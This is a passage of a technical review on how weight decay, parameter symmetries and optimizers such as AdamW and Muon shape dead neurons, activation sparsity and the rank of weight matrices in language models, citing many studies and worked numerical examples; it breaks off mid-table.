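Many current models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix to save memory. Rescaling then applies to each group as a whole, and *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) shows that, without rotary positions, the heads in a group must also share one rotation. The L2 penalty then favours low rank for the group's products taken together. A direction disappears from a shared value matrix only if the heads' combined support for it is too weak.

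The value-output rank barely changed in Han and colleagues' Llama-2 models, where eight heads share each value matrix, or in OLMo-2-1B, where every head has its own. Sharing may help explain the stable rank in the Llama-2 models, but not in OLMo-2-1B.

Newer models combine several of these features. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with shared keys and values, normalised queries and keys, and rotary position encoding only in the layers where tokens attend to nearby text. Its other attention layers use no position encoding. Weight decay can therefore affect the query-key product differently in different layers of the same model.

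#### Why the value-output product resists decay

The rank of the query-key product fell, even though rotary positions and normalisation both weaken the theoretical case for a low-rank solution there. The theorem applies more cleanly to the value-output product, whose rank hardly moved. The architecture alone therefore doesn't explain the results, and the support from the data must also matter.

The two-factor example suggests an explanation. If the targets range from 0.2 to 1, rank falls gradually as λ increases. If all five targets are 0.5, the product keeps all five directions until λ reaches 0.5 and then loses them together. The value-output rank of the Llama-2 models stayed stable up to λ = 1.0 and then collapsed, which looks more like the second case. Perhaps the features a head copies matter about equally, while a few of its comparisons between tokens matter much more than the rest.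 One could check this by removing each direction of the two products in turn and measuring how much the loss rises.

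## Dead, duplicate and rarely active neurons

A neuron is easier to check than a direction of a matrix, because its weights have either vanished or they haven't. Large language models contain many neurons that are inactive on nearly all text, and in some layers of one 66-billion-parameter model, most neurons never fired in a large test. But most studies recorded only the neurons' outputs, and an inactive neuron can still have large weights. The few studies that measured weights found many neurons with vanished weights only in models that had a ReLU gate or used an older way of applying weight decay. With AdamW, the best available estimate is about 1% of neurons, from a small model.

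### What a collapsed neuron looks like

A neuron collapses when its weights all go to zero or match another neuron's. Either form of collapse can be detected from the weights but not from how often the neuron fires. A ReLU neuron without a bias fires whenever its weighted sum is positive, and dividing its weights by a billion doesn't change the sign of that sum. Counting zero outputs can therefore miss a collapsed neuron.

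Embeddings show roughly how small a weight becomes when the data give it no support. *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (2026) examined OLMoE, an open language model trained on 5.13 trillion tokens with AdamW and λ = 0.1. Unlike Olmo 3, OLMoE applies decay to its input embeddings. The vectors of 251 tokens had nearly vanished, and 250 of these had lengths of about 3 × 10⁻¹². None of the 251 tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million training tokens, while every token that did occur had a vector at least 0.11 long. The run lasted 26 to 27 decay times, and e⁻²⁶ is about 5 × 10⁻¹², so decay alone explains the tiny lengths.

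This case does not involve symmetry, since a token that never appears gets no gradient. But the gap between 10⁻¹² and 0.11 shows how distinct weights that get no gradient can become in a long run. If many neurons had stopped getting any gradient early in training, their weights should be just as easy to spot.

### Silent on 99% of tokens, with large weights

Take the earlier example of a neuron that responds only to chemical formulas, and suppose that these make up 1% of the tokens. The neuron's input is 1 on those tokens and 0 on all others. The incoming weight is 10, the bias is −5 and the outgoing weight is 3:

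| Tokens | Weighted sum | After ReLU | Added to the layer's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (other text) | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% (formulas) | 5 | 5 | 15 |

The neuron is silent on 99% of tokens, but it has large weights and isn't close to any mirror.

Collapse would in fact tend to remove such neurons first. Suppose the product unit from earlier is needed on only a share f of the examples and has an input of zero on the rest. The loss is then f × ½(uw − y)² plus the penalty λ/2·(u² + w²), and the balanced solution is

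uw = y − λ/f.

The unit survives only if λ is below f × y. With y = 4, a unit needed on every example survives any λ below 4, while one needed on 1% of examples survives only if λ is below 0.04. Strong decay should therefore leave fewer rarely active neurons with substantial weights. AdamW weakens this effect because it divides each gradient by its typical size, which is also smaller for a rarely used neuron.

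### Silent neurons in OPT, T5 and Vision Transformers

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) report the highest published share of dead neurons in a large model. They studied OPT, Meta's family of open language models, which have ReLU layers and 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They ran over 20 million tokens of varied text and code through the models and called a neuron dead if it never fired. In the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of the neurons in some layers were dead. All the layers with a substantial share of dead neurons were in the first half of the network, and larger models had more dead neurons.

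Some of these neurons may respond only to very rare inputs, as Voita and colleagues acknowledge. A neuron that fires on one token in seven million has about a 6% chance of staying silent for 20 million tokens, but it would have fired roughly 26,000 times on OPT's 180 billion training tokens. They did not measure the weights, so it is unknown how many of the dead neurons had weights that had shrunk to nearly zero, though anyone could check because the models are public.

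The family's 350-million-parameter model had no dead neurons. It normalises the vectors after each attention and feed-forward block, while the other models normalise them before. This comparison of released models is not a controlled experiment, but it suggests that an architectural detail can affect the number of dead neurons more than model size does.

Li, You and colleagues (2022, *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*) measured how many neurons fire on each input in two other transformers with ReLU, the text model T5 and the Vision Transformer. At the start of training, about 50% of the neurons in T5-Base fired on a typical token. By the end, 2.7% did, ranging from 1.1% to 12.0% across layers. The final average in the Vision Transformer was 6.3%. Deeper and wider models had a smaller percentage of active neurons, but the number of active neurons still rose with width.

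Although a trained T5-Base uses only 3% of its neurons at a time, Li and colleagues found no dead neurons in its first layer, and the other layers looked similar. Even the least active neuron fired on about four of the 409,600 tokens they used. Voita and colleagues' larger sample doesn't explain why OPT differs, since more text can only lower a count of dead neurons.

### Which symmetries a gated layer keeps

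Most current language models no longer use plain ReLU layers. *Prox* (2026) lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among the models with SwiGLU, a gated layer in which every neuron has three sets of weights. The gate weights b and the up weights a both multiply the input x, and the down weights d carry the result to the output:

contribution = SiLU(b·x) × (a·x) × d,

where SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is a smooth relative of ReLU.

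Such a layer keeps the swap symmetry, so training can still get trapped at duplicate neurons. It also keeps the rescaling between a and d, which works with negative factors too. The gate weights can't be rescaled this way because SiLU is curved. For instance, doubling its input from 1 to 2 more than doubles its output, from 0.73 to 1.76.

Multiplying both a and d by −1 is a special case of the rescaling, so the layer has a mirror symmetry. The mirror is the set of points where a and d are both zero, and by Ziyin's theorem gradient steps can't leave it. The gate weights can have any size there, and only decay changes them, because their gradient is proportional to both a·x and d. Computing the three gradients directly shows that they are all zero whenever any two of the three sets of weights are zero.

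Gating also changes how weight decay affects neurons with small weights. *Dead Directions* (2026) proves that when all the weights shrink together, a SwiGLU neuron's contribution falls with the third power of their size, while an ordinary neuron's falls with the second. For example, suppose a single SwiGLU unit has x = 1 and a target of y = 4. If all three weights equal a small number t, SiLU(t) is about t/2 and the contribution is about t³/2, which lowers the loss by 2t³. An L2 penalty with λ = 0.1 adds 0.15t². Below t = 0.05, increasing t raises the penalty more than it lowers the loss, so the weights shrink to zero. An ungated unit with the same target would grow from any nonzero starting point, because it lowers the loss by 4t² while the penalty adds only 0.1t².

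For a gated neuron, any L2 penalty makes zero a local minimum, no matter how weak the penalty or how strong the target. The penalty therefore makes it harder for neurons that are already tiny to grow, but we can't infer from this how many neurons become tiny. The analysis also changes under AdamW, which divides out the small size of the gradient.

### Activation sparsity in current models

SiLU's output is almost never exactly zero, so counting zeros doesn't work for gated models. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) instead measured the largest share of activations they could set to zero while keeping 99% of the model's benchmark performance. For each token, they kept the largest activations until these made up a chosen fraction of the total absolute value, and set the rest to zero. With activations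 of 6, 3, 0.6 and 0.4 and a target of 90%, they would keep the first two and set the other half to zero.

In Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and Qwen2.5, this share tended to rise with model size and was usually highest for the product of the gate and up branches. It also varied a lot between tasks. A neuron that is dispensable on one token or task may be needed on another, so these results are about rarely needed neurons, not missing ones.

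Some recent models use the square of ReLU, which gives exact zeros. *BitSparse* (2026) reports that in a 162-million-parameter transformer the share of zero activations rose from about 50% to 82% during training. In Nemotron-H-8B, a model that combines attention with other kinds of layer, the share was 92.7%.

Szatkowski and colleagues and *BitSparse* measured activations. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) counted small individual weights in 1.2-billion-parameter models trained with AdamW and found more of them as the weight decay coefficient λ rose from 0 to 3. But it used fixed thresholds such as 0.001, so shrinking every weight by the same factor would also raise the count. At λ = 3 the model failed, with a perplexity of 773. Identifying vanished neurons requires measuring all of a neuron's weights together, and two studies did something close to this.

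### Vanished weights behind a ReLU gate

Lomeli, Douze and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic activations*, trained gated language models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters with AdamW and λ = 0.1. One version used ReLU instead of SiLU in the gate. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model of this version, the gate's output was zero 94.8% of the time, and a large fraction of the neurons had practically vanished, with gate weight vectors less than a thousandth of the average length.

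When Lomeli and colleagues instead trained with SiLU and switched to ReLU for the last 5% of training, the model had no vanished neurons, but 79.9% of the gate's outputs were still zero. This is the clearest evidence in a model of practical size that activations can be sparse without neurons collapsing.

The neurons may have vanished because ReLU blocks the gradient to all three sets of a neuron's weights when the weighted sum in its gate is negative for every token. Weight decay then shrinks all three in proportion, which doesn't change the sign of the sum, so the neuron stays off. With SiLU, a neuron can recover because some gradient still passes when the sum is negative. In this explanation, the neuron stops activating before its weights vanish, whereas in symmetry-driven collapse the weights shrink while the neuron is still in use.

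The comparison isn't a perfect test of the two explanations, because replacing ReLU with SiLU also removes a symmetry. With ReLU, multiplying a neuron's gate weights by a positive constant and dividing its up or down weights by the same constant leaves the output unchanged. But the swap symmetry and the mirror at a = d = 0 exist in both versions, and they weren't enough to make neurons vanish in the SiLU model. Lomeli and colleagues looked only at the gate weights, though, so they could have missed a SiLU neuron that had lost its up and down weights but kept its gate.

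The amount of decay gives a rough estimate of when the neurons stopped activating. Decay alone takes 6.9 decay times to shrink weights by a factor of 1,000. The paper gives the learning rate as 0.003 in one place and the peak as 0.0008 in another. Over 47,000 steps with a cosine schedule, the first would give about 7.1 decay times and the second about 1.9. If 0.003 is right, decay alone could have shrunk the weights this much, but only in neurons that stopped receiving gradients almost at the start of training. At 0.0008, decay would leave 15% of a weight, so gradients must have caused most of the shrinkage.

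### Vanished weights under Adam with an L2 penalty

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) provides more direct evidence that weight decay can remove neurons, from a small language model trained on 393 million tokens of simple children's stories. Most conditions used Adam with an L2 penalty, and one used AdamW. A neuron counts as nearly unused if the norm of its outgoing weights is less than a tenth of the average in its layer.

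Adam with an L2 penalty divides both the gradient and the decay by the gradient's typical size, s, whereas AdamW divides only the gradient. With the L2 penalty, decay therefore shrinks a weight by a fraction of about ηλ/s per step, so a neuron whose gradients are ten times smaller than average decays ten times faster. As its incoming weights shrink, the gradient on its outgoing weights shrinks too, and vice versa, so the decay speeds up.

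To test whether this imbalance causes neurons to disappear, the experiment scaled each neuron's decay in proportion to the size of its gradients while leaving the average decay unchanged:

| Training method | Share of neurons nearly unused |
|---|---|
| Adam with an L2 penalty | about 26% |
| The same, with decay balanced for each neuron | 1.3% |
| AdamW, λ = 0.1 | 0.9% |

The first figure follows from the paper's statement that balancing removed 95% of the nearly unused neurons. Balancing also lowered the validation loss slightly in every run, so the neurons lost without it had been worth keeping.

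This supports the theory's central idea that a neuron disappears when decay is strong relative to its support from the data. A second intervention equalised the gradients while leaving each neuron's ratio of gradient to decay unchanged. This should have had little effect on the count, but it raised the share to 30.7%, possibly because the adjustment was noisy.

The AdamW result also fits the earlier prediction that AdamW rarely deletes neurons, although Ziyin cites work in which Adam-type optimizers do converge to symmetric points. The run was also short. If it used the same 24,000 steps and learning rate as the others, it lasted about 2.4 decay times, and an unsupported weight would have shrunk to 9% of its initial size, barely below the cutoff of a tenth. A longer run might therefore show more unused neurons.

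### Why trained neurons fire so rarely

Neurons can fall silent for reasons that don't depend on symmetry. One is the direction of the first gradient steps. Li and colleagues prove that at the start of training, the average gradient lowers the output of every active neuron, whatever the data. If neuron i has output aᵢ and outgoing weights vᵢ, the layer produces the sum of all aᵢvᵢ. For a squared error with target y, the slope of the loss with respect to aᵢ is

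aᵢ‖vᵢ‖² + (terms with vᵢ·vⱼ) − vᵢ·y.

The outgoing weights start out random, independent and zero on average, so the last two parts average to zero. Only aᵢ‖vᵢ‖² is left, and it is positive for any neuron that fires. Random outputs are mostly errors, and the quickest way to reduce them is to lower the neurons' activations. With ReLU, this pushes many weighted sums below zero. The proof stops applying once the outgoing weights have adapted to the data, but the share of active neurons in T5 falls mostly early in training and then stays low.

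Experiments with other activations support this explanation over symmetry. Li and colleagues trained BERT, an earlier text model, with four activation functions. With ReLU, GELU and sigmoid, the weighted sums shifted toward negative values, where the output is close to zero. With tanh they did not, and the model did not become sparse. If mirror symmetry at zero weights caused the shift, we would expect to see it with tanh, which maps zero to zero, instead of with sigmoid, which maps zero to ½. The tanh model was also less accurate, so its training may have differed in other ways.

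Large early steps could even push a ReLU neuron so far that it never fires again. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) found that activation sparsity settled within about 1,000 steps when training included a penalty on activation size. At the recommended penalty strength, over 30% of the neurons stayed silent throughout a batch of about a million tokens. Weight decay can't be the main reason for this early change, because 1,000 steps are only a tenth of a decay time even at a learning rate of 0.001 and λ = 0.1. But the penalty acts directly on activations, so the result isn't evidence about ordinary training. No experiment appears to have varied the early learning rate of a large model and counted both silent neurons and vanished weights.

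A negative bias can also silence a neuron with large weights, as in the chemistry example. Sparse activation doesn't require one, since T5's feed-forward layers activate sparsely without biases. A neuron's weighted sum can still be mostly negative if its inputs share a common component and its incoming weights point against that component. For OPT, which has biases, comparing the biases and weights of the dead neurons would show whether negative biases silence them while their weights remain large. No one appears to have published this comparison.

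Some neurons are rarely active because they respond to rare features in text. In the largest OPT model, Voita and colleagues found 5,351 neurons that each respond to between one and five tokens, usually variants of one word, such as "weather" with and without a capital letter. They suggest that early layers can have neurons for individual words because there are relatively few words, and that larger models have more neurons available. This would leave surplus neurons with no function, and the theory also predicts collapse in that situation.

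But sparsity in general does not require rare features. Li and colleagues trained Vision Transformers on images of random pixels, which have no features to detect, and fewer than 10% of the neurons in each layer were active. Replacing all the labels with random ones gave the same result. When they generated new random images and labels throughout training, so that no pair was repeated, about 10 to 20% of neurons in the middle layers were active. That is still far below the 50% active at the start of training, so sparsity does not require repeated data either.

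Sparse activation may also make a network less sensitive to errors in its weights and inputs. If every outgoing weight changes by a random amount with variance ε², the change in each of the layer's outputs has variance ε² times the sum of the squared activations. The loss is therefore flatter in these directions when fewer neurons are active. Input noise also passes only through active neurons.

Li and colleagues tested the benefit of sparsity by allowing only the 128 most active of the 3,072 neurons in each layer to fire. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs stayed at 74.8%, while accuracy on photographs with added Gaussian noise rose from 39.5% to 42.3%. When 40% of the training labels were wrong, the limit raised accuracy from 59.4% to 62.1%. More sparsity sometimes lowered accuracy. When they used a penalty on the activations instead, accuracy on the noisy photographs was 42.8% with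 4.5% of neurons active but 40.3% with 1.6% active. These experiments show that sparsity can make a network more robust. They do not show that a pressure toward robustness or flatness makes ordinary networks sparse, and no experiment appears to separate the effect of that pressure from the effects of early gradients or symmetry.

### The missing count of duplicates

None of these studies counted duplicate neurons. This is a serious gap, because AdamW should let neurons merge more readily than it deletes them, and Chen and colleagues found duplicates in their image classifiers. As of late 2026, no one appears to have published such a count for a large language model with gated layers.

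A search for duplicate neurons would need only a model's published weights. Researchers call the grouping of neurons into near-copies condensation, and *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (2025) measures it by the cosine of the angle between two neurons' weights, which is 1 when they point the same way. In a ReLU layer without biases, one neuron can replace two whose incoming weights have a cosine of 1, even if those weights differ in length. In a SwiGLU layer, the two neurons' gate weights must be identical, but their up weights need only be proportional.

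A layer of Lomeli and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model has 11,008 neurons, or about 60 million pairs. Each neuron has 2,048 gate weights, so the gate weight vectors of two unrelated neurons would typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. Chen and colleagues' cutoff corresponds to a cosine of 0.95 for neurons whose weight vectors have equal norm, so large groups of duplicates would be easy to detect.

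## The rank of whole weight matrices and how far they compress

Duplicate neurons would also lower the rank of a layer's weight matrix, because two identical rows add only one direction. The rank of whole matrices is therefore a broader test for collapse than a count of vanished neurons. In nearly every network measured, a few singular values grow much larger than the rest during training. But a matrix with uneven singular values can still have full rank, and some of the unevenness appears even without weight decay. In a 500-million-parameter language model trained with ordinary weight decay, splitting the matrices into low-rank factors reduced the model's size by only about 12%.

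### A rank bound for SGD with weight decay

*Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization* (Galanti, Gupte and colleagues, 2022) proves, without relying on symmetry, that SGD with weight decay keeps every weight matrix close to a matrix of limited rank. In a fully connected layer, the gradient from one example is a column of error signals times a row of inputs, which has rank one. A batch of B examples therefore adds a matrix of rank at most B to the weights, and n steps add one of rank at most nB. Over those n steps, decay shrinks the earlier weights by a factor of (1 − ηλ)ⁿ. Once those older weights are negligible, the matrix is nearly a sum of nB rank-one matrices.

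If the overall size of the matrix has settled, it lies within a fraction ε of its own norm from a matrix of rank at most

B × ln(2/ε) / (ηλ).

Here ηλ is the fraction by which decay shrinks the weights at each step, which Galanti and colleagues write as 2μλ. The bound is the number of examples the network trains on in ln(2/ε) decay times. This number is multiplied by the number of image positions for a convolutional layer, and by the number of tokens in each text for a transformer layer, because each position or token adds a rank-one term.

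The table gives the bound at ε = 0.3, which allows the low-rank matrix to differ from the true one by up to 30% of the true matrix's norm. The ResNet-18 row uses the most favourable values possible, a single image position and a batch size of one. The language model is the largest in Andriianov and colleagues' study, with λ = 0.1 and an assumed learning rate of 0.001.

| Network | Highest possible rank | Rank-one pieces per step | ηλ | Bound |
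|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very wide image classifier | 10,000 | 6 | 0.0016 | 7,100 |
| ResNet-18, widest layer | 512 | 1 | 0.00006 | 31,600 |
| LLaMA, 500M parameters | 1,280 | 131,072 | 0.0001 | 2.5 billion |

Galanti and colleagues trained the very wide classifier to show that the bound can be informative, and it is informative at a constant learning rate. But their usual schedule divides the learning rate by ten three times. If this run followed that schedule, the bound would be a thousand times higher at the end of training and would no longer restrict the rank.

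For the language model, the bound doesn't restrict the rank at any learning rate or weight decay, because one step alone can add 131,072 rank-one pieces, about 100 times the model's width. The bound would restrict the rank only if 1.9 decay times covered fewer than 1,280 tokens, barely more than one 1,024-token training sequence. The proof also fails for AdamW, because dividing each entry of a low-rank gradient by a different number can produce a full-rank update.

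### Batch size had little effect without decay

The experiments are more informative than the bound. Galanti and colleagues trained ResNet-18, VGG-16, a small Vision Transformer and several fully connected networks with SGD, mostly on CIFAR-10. They counted the singular values above a small cutoff, usually a thousandth of the matrix's norm. This test is stricter than pseudo-rank because a direction has to become very weak before it stops being counted. Higher learning rates, stronger weight decay and smaller batches all tended to lower the rank. Without weight decay (λ = 0), changing the batch size or learning rate had almost no effect on the rank.

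Gradient noise alone therefore had little effect on the rank of these networks, even though most of them trained for 500 passes over the data. In Ziyin's factorisation problem, by contrast, noise lowered the rank without any weight decay.

The effect of batch size in the runs with decay doesn't show that noise assists decay either, because Galanti and colleagues fixed the number of passes, so smaller batches meant more steps and more total decay. In one of their ResNet-18 setups (η = 0.005 and λ = 0.006), a batch size of 8 would give about 24 decay times by their formula, and a batch size of 128 only 1.5. Comparing batch sizes at the same number of steps would separate the effect of noise from that of total decay.

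In each layer of ResNet-18 and VGG-16, the singular values formed a group of large values and a group of small ones. The batch size hardly changed the number in each group, but smaller batches made the large values larger and the small ones smaller. The rank fell because some of the small values dropped below the cutoff.

### Uneven singular values in four kinds of network

Later studies mostly use effective rank, which has no cutoff. To compute it, divide each singular value by the sum of all of them to get its share pᵢ. The effective rank is then

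exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

The effective rank equals the number of singular values when they are all equal, and it approaches 1 when one of them dominates. The earlier matrix, with singular values 10, 5, 4.5 and 0.5, has an effective rank of 3.1 and a strict rank of 4.

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis, followed the singular values of every weight matrix through training on four tasks:

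| Task | Network | Optimizer | Values of λ compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying CIFAR-10 photographs | VGG-16, convolutional | SGD with momentum | 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 |
| Generating handwritten digits | U-Net, which shrinks an image and expands it again | AdamW | 0, 0.1, 1, 10 |
| Recognising speech | LSTM, which reads a sequence step by step | AdamW | 0, 0.1, 1, 10 |
| Modelling Wikipedia text | Transformer | AdamW | 0, 0.1, 1, 10 |

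In all four networks, the largest singular values grew disproportionately, and effective rank fell during training in nearly every matrix, by amounts that varied between layers. Yunis presents the results as colour maps of the entropy (the sum in the exponent) divided by the highest possible rank. The maps show the direction of change clearly, but their values can't be compared directly with effective ranks from other studies.

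Stronger weight decay lowered effective rank further on every task. With too much decay, all the weights shrank toward zero and the network stopped working. Some of these settings are far beyond normal practice. The thesis's standard recipe for VGG-16 uses λ = 0.0001, which gives about 3.4 decay times with momentum. If the comparison used the same schedule, λ = 0.001 gave 34 decay times and λ = 0.1 gave 3,400. For the U-Net, λ = 0.1 would give 1.4 decay times and λ = 10 would give about 140.

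To test whether the small singular values mattered, Yunis set the lower half of each matrix's singular values to zero, except in the last matrix, without further training. The loss stayed close to that of the full network on all four tasks. Removing the upper half instead gave a much worse approximation. The directions with the smaller singular values were therefore nearly dispensable, even though training had not removed them.

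### Ordinary and spectral weight decay at 500 million parameters

Storing a matrix as two low-rank factors saves space only when the rank is well below the maximum. A matrix with m rows and n columns contains mn numbers, while two factors of rank r contain r(m + n). For a square matrix, the factors are smaller only if r is less than half the width, so removing half the singular values, as Yunis did, would save nothing.

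Andriianov and colleagues measured how much one can save in practice. They compared ordinary weight decay with the nuclear-norm update described earlier, which they call spectral weight decay, in LLaMA-type models with 124, 257 and 500 million parameters trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. After training, they replaced each weight matrix with two factors at its own effective rank, leaving the embeddings and output layer intact. Andriianov and colleagues then found the greatest compression that kept the validation loss within 4% of the best uncompressed model of the same size. At 500 million parameters, the results were:

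| Training method | Compression | Inference speed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weight decay | 1.14× | 1.01× |
| Spectral weight decay | 1.89× | 1.18× |

A 4% increase in loss is substantial. At a loss of 3, it is an increase of 0.12, which raises perplexity by about 13%. Even with this allowance, the model with ordinary decay compressed very little. The spectral result shows that the data didn't require such high rank, since a model with much lower effective rank could reach nearly the same loss. Ordinary training did not produce such a model, which is direct evidence that ordinary decay pushes only weakly toward low rank at this scale.

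The compression ratio makes the matrices look closer to full rank than they are. For a single 1,280-by-1,280 matrix, a ratio of 1.14 means keeping 561 of the 1,280 directions, which is fewer than half, and a ratio of 1.89 means keeping 339. Cutting each matrix at its effective rank may also be a poor choice for the ordinary model, since a different cutoff might compress it further within the same loss allowance.

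More importantly, the 1.14× figure doesn't measure the effect of ordinary decay, because there is no matching figure for a model without decay, which might compress just as well. Andriianov and colleagues included both controls, no decay and ordinary decay, when they trained a fully connected network on 3,000 handwritten digits with 60% of the labels randomly replaced. Its accuracy on correctly labelled test digits was 45.7% without decay, 45.8% with ordinary decay and 63.6% with spectral decay. Ordinary decay did nothing to stop the network from memorising the wrong labels, although this was a small image task, not language modelling.

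It is also unclear whether the compression results apply to much larger models. Wider matrices could have more directions that the model doesn't need, but training on more text could lead the model to use them. The three models were trained on the same dataset with nearly the same number of tokens per parameter, so we can't tell from them which effect is stronger. Current language models often train on hundreds of tokens per parameter or more, and Han and colleagues found nearly full-rank attention matrices in a 1-billion-parameter model trained at such a ratio.

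Removing directions after training is much harder than discouraging them from the start. When Andriianov and colleagues applied spectral decay for 1,000 steps to a finished 124-million-parameter model, the effective rank fell by 15.9% and the loss rose by 2.46%. Applying it during pretraining had more than halved the effective rank of the 257-million-parameter model and raised the loss by 1.1%. This suggests that a finished model relies on directions it could have learned to do without.

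Low effective rank is also easier to achieve than exactly low rank. Andriianov and colleagues compared their usual update with one that sets small singular values to exactly zero at every step. Both models followed nearly the same effective-rank curve, but the one with exact zeros ended with a higher loss. This may be because a direction the model doesn't need early in training can become useful later, and exact zeros make it harder to recover.

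### Large directions learn first

Effective rank can fall without decay or noise because strong directions grow faster than weak ones. For a balanced product of two matrices, the growth equation from the attention layers with λ = 0 is

dσ/dt = 2σ(s − σ),

where σ is a singular value of the product and s is its target. As before, growth is slow while σ is small, and a larger target makes it faster.

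Small initial weights produce low effective rank early in training. For example, a strong direction might have a target of 1 and a weak one a target of 0.5. If both start at 0.001, the weak direction has reached only 0.05 when the strong one reaches 0.75, so the product is almost rank one. If both start at 0.3, the weak direction has reached 0.40 when the strong one reaches 0.75.

The effect is temporary when the data determine both targets. By t = 10, the weak direction is within about 0.01 of 0.5 from either start. The effect can last if training stops early or if many solutions fit the data equally well, because gradient descent may then reach a solution that uses only the strong directions. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio, 2026) cites proofs that, when a matrix is recovered from too few measurements to determine it, gradient descent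 from near zero finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm. Galanti and colleagues describe the general version of this claim as refuted, and cite later work suggesting that gradient descent favours low rank itself. In both accounts, the preference for simple solutions depends on the starting weights.

The networks in Yunis's thesis only partly match this theory. Their large singular values grew faster, as the equation predicts. But the theory for deep linear networks assumes that the layers are balanced at the start of training, with the output directions of one layer lined up with the input directions of the next. Yunis found no such alignment then and only a weak, changing amount later. The similar growth pattern may therefore have a different cause.

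### Gradients and the structure of the data

An uneven gradient is a more general candidate explanation, because it requires neither small initial weights nor aligned layers. A gradient's singular values measure how strongly it pushes on each direction. Plain gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, so a direction that always gets ten times the push of another changes ten times as much.

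This differs from the rank-one argument behind Galanti and colleagues' bound. With 131,072 tokens in a batch, the gradient of a 1,280-wide matrix can easily have full rank. Its effective rank can still be low if most tokens' gradients lie along a few common directions.

The structure of the data determines much of this unevenness. Yunis trained a fully connected classifier, VGG-16 and an LSTM on either true or random labels for the same inputs, all at a constant learning rate. The middle layers had lower effective rank with true labels. This was clearest in the fully connected classifier, which fitted both sets of labels perfectly, so a failure to learn the random labels can't explain the difference there.

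The inputs were the same, so their spectrum doesn't explain the difference either. The cause must be how the labels relate to the inputs. True labels let a network treat many examples alike, while random labels force it to tell apart examples whose content is unrelated to their labels. Yunis's description implies that these runs had no weight decay, so decay is not necessary for the effect. The runs still had gradient noise from random batches.

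The modular-addition task, in which Nanda and colleagues had found grokking, gives a clearer case. Yunis trained on 90% of the possible sums without weight decay, and the network's effective rank still fell as it began to get new sums right. If Yunis kept the full-batch training that Nanda and colleagues used, there was no gradient noise either. When the network trained without decay on the usual, smaller share of the sums, no low-rank solution appeared. Enough data can therefore favour a low-rank solution by itself, while decay matters more when the network could memorise the training examples instead.

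However, the gradient's spectrum depends on the optimizer as well as the data. *Muown* (2026) measured batch gradients in language models trained with two related optimizers, Muon and a variant that controls the length of each row of the weights. The variant's gradients had higher effective rank in all six types of transformer matrix, from early in training to the end. The optimizer affects the weights, which affect later gradients, so low-rank gradients are partly a result of training and not only a cause of low-rank weights.

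### Muon and AdamW

Muon is a good test of the gradient explanation because it changes a weight matrix about equally in every direction of the update. Any gradient matrix can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain its directions and Σ contains its singular values. Muon takes a running average of gradients and replaces its singular values with ones, so the update is approximately UVᵀ. If the singular values of the average are 10, 1 and 0.1, plain gradient descent changes the first direction a hundred times as much as the third, while Muon changes all three about equally. AdamW rescales individual entries, which doesn't equalise the directions.

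If uneven updates cause uneven weights, Muon should produce higher effective rank, and several comparisons with Adam or AdamW found that it does:

- *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) compared transformers with gated and ungated feed-forward layers over 10 random seeds. Muon's singular values were more even from the start of training, while Adam's evenness fluctuated.
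- *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) found higher stable rank under Muon for the query, key and value matrices separately, throughout training.
- *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) found higher stable and effective rank in most layers of three networks that classify 3D shapes. In the final layer of one of them, the effective rank of the internal vectors was about twice as high under Muon.

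Andriianov and colleagues used the same weight decay coefficient, 0.1, for every optimizer they compared. Muon and SOAP, which both use the matrix structure of the gradient, ended with higher effective rank than the others. The equal coefficient doesn't guarantee equal decay, since the amount per step also depends on each optimizer's learning rate. Still, the difference is hard to attribute to decay, because the other optimizers, including Adam, all reached similar ranks.

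Two modifications of Muon link the high effective rank of its weights more closely to the equal singular values of its updates. *Muonᵖ* (2026) raises the singular values of each update to a fractional power instead of making them equal, so they stay partly uneven. Effective rank then fell sharply early in training and kept falling, whereas under ordinary Muon it declined slowly. *Spectrally Targeted Muon* (2026) equalised only the singular values above or below a threshold, and found that equalising the large ones was mainly responsible for the even singular values of the weights. So Muon keeps effective rank high mostly by stopping a few strong directions from dominating the updates, and less by strengthening weak ones.

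Theory suggests that this difference between optimizers doesn't require weight decay. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, Muon's solution has higher effective rank than Adam's at every loss between zero and the starting value. The formulas for the two solutions depend on the data and contain no decay term.

The size of the effect depends on the task. Beneventano and colleagues trained a small language model on Shakespeare and a small Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10, with three runs for each optimizer. Stable rank fell under AdamW in the language model but not in the Vision Transformer, and Muon preserved it in both. Muon gave a lower validation loss on the text, while AdamW performed better on the images. These results are a useful counterexample to the idea that AdamW always lowers the rank, but they need caution. The models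 were small, and an AI system did most of the research and wrote nearly all of the paper, with human authors checking it.

Pushing weights directly toward low rank can also raise the loss more with Muon than with Adam. To bring the average effective rank to about 300, Andriianov and colleagues needed a spectral decay coefficient of 0.8 with Adam but only 0.4 with Muon. As rank fell, however, the validation loss rose much more steeply with Muon, because Muon had spread what the model learned over more directions.

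### The part left for decay and noise

A simple example shows how effective rank can fall without the loss of any direction, and what decay then adds. Suppose a matrix starts with 100 equal singular values of 1. Training raises ten of them to 20, and the other 90 get no gradient. If decay then acts for three decay times while the data hold the ten strong directions at 20, the result is:

| Stage | Ten strong values | Other 90 values | Effective rank | Strict rank |
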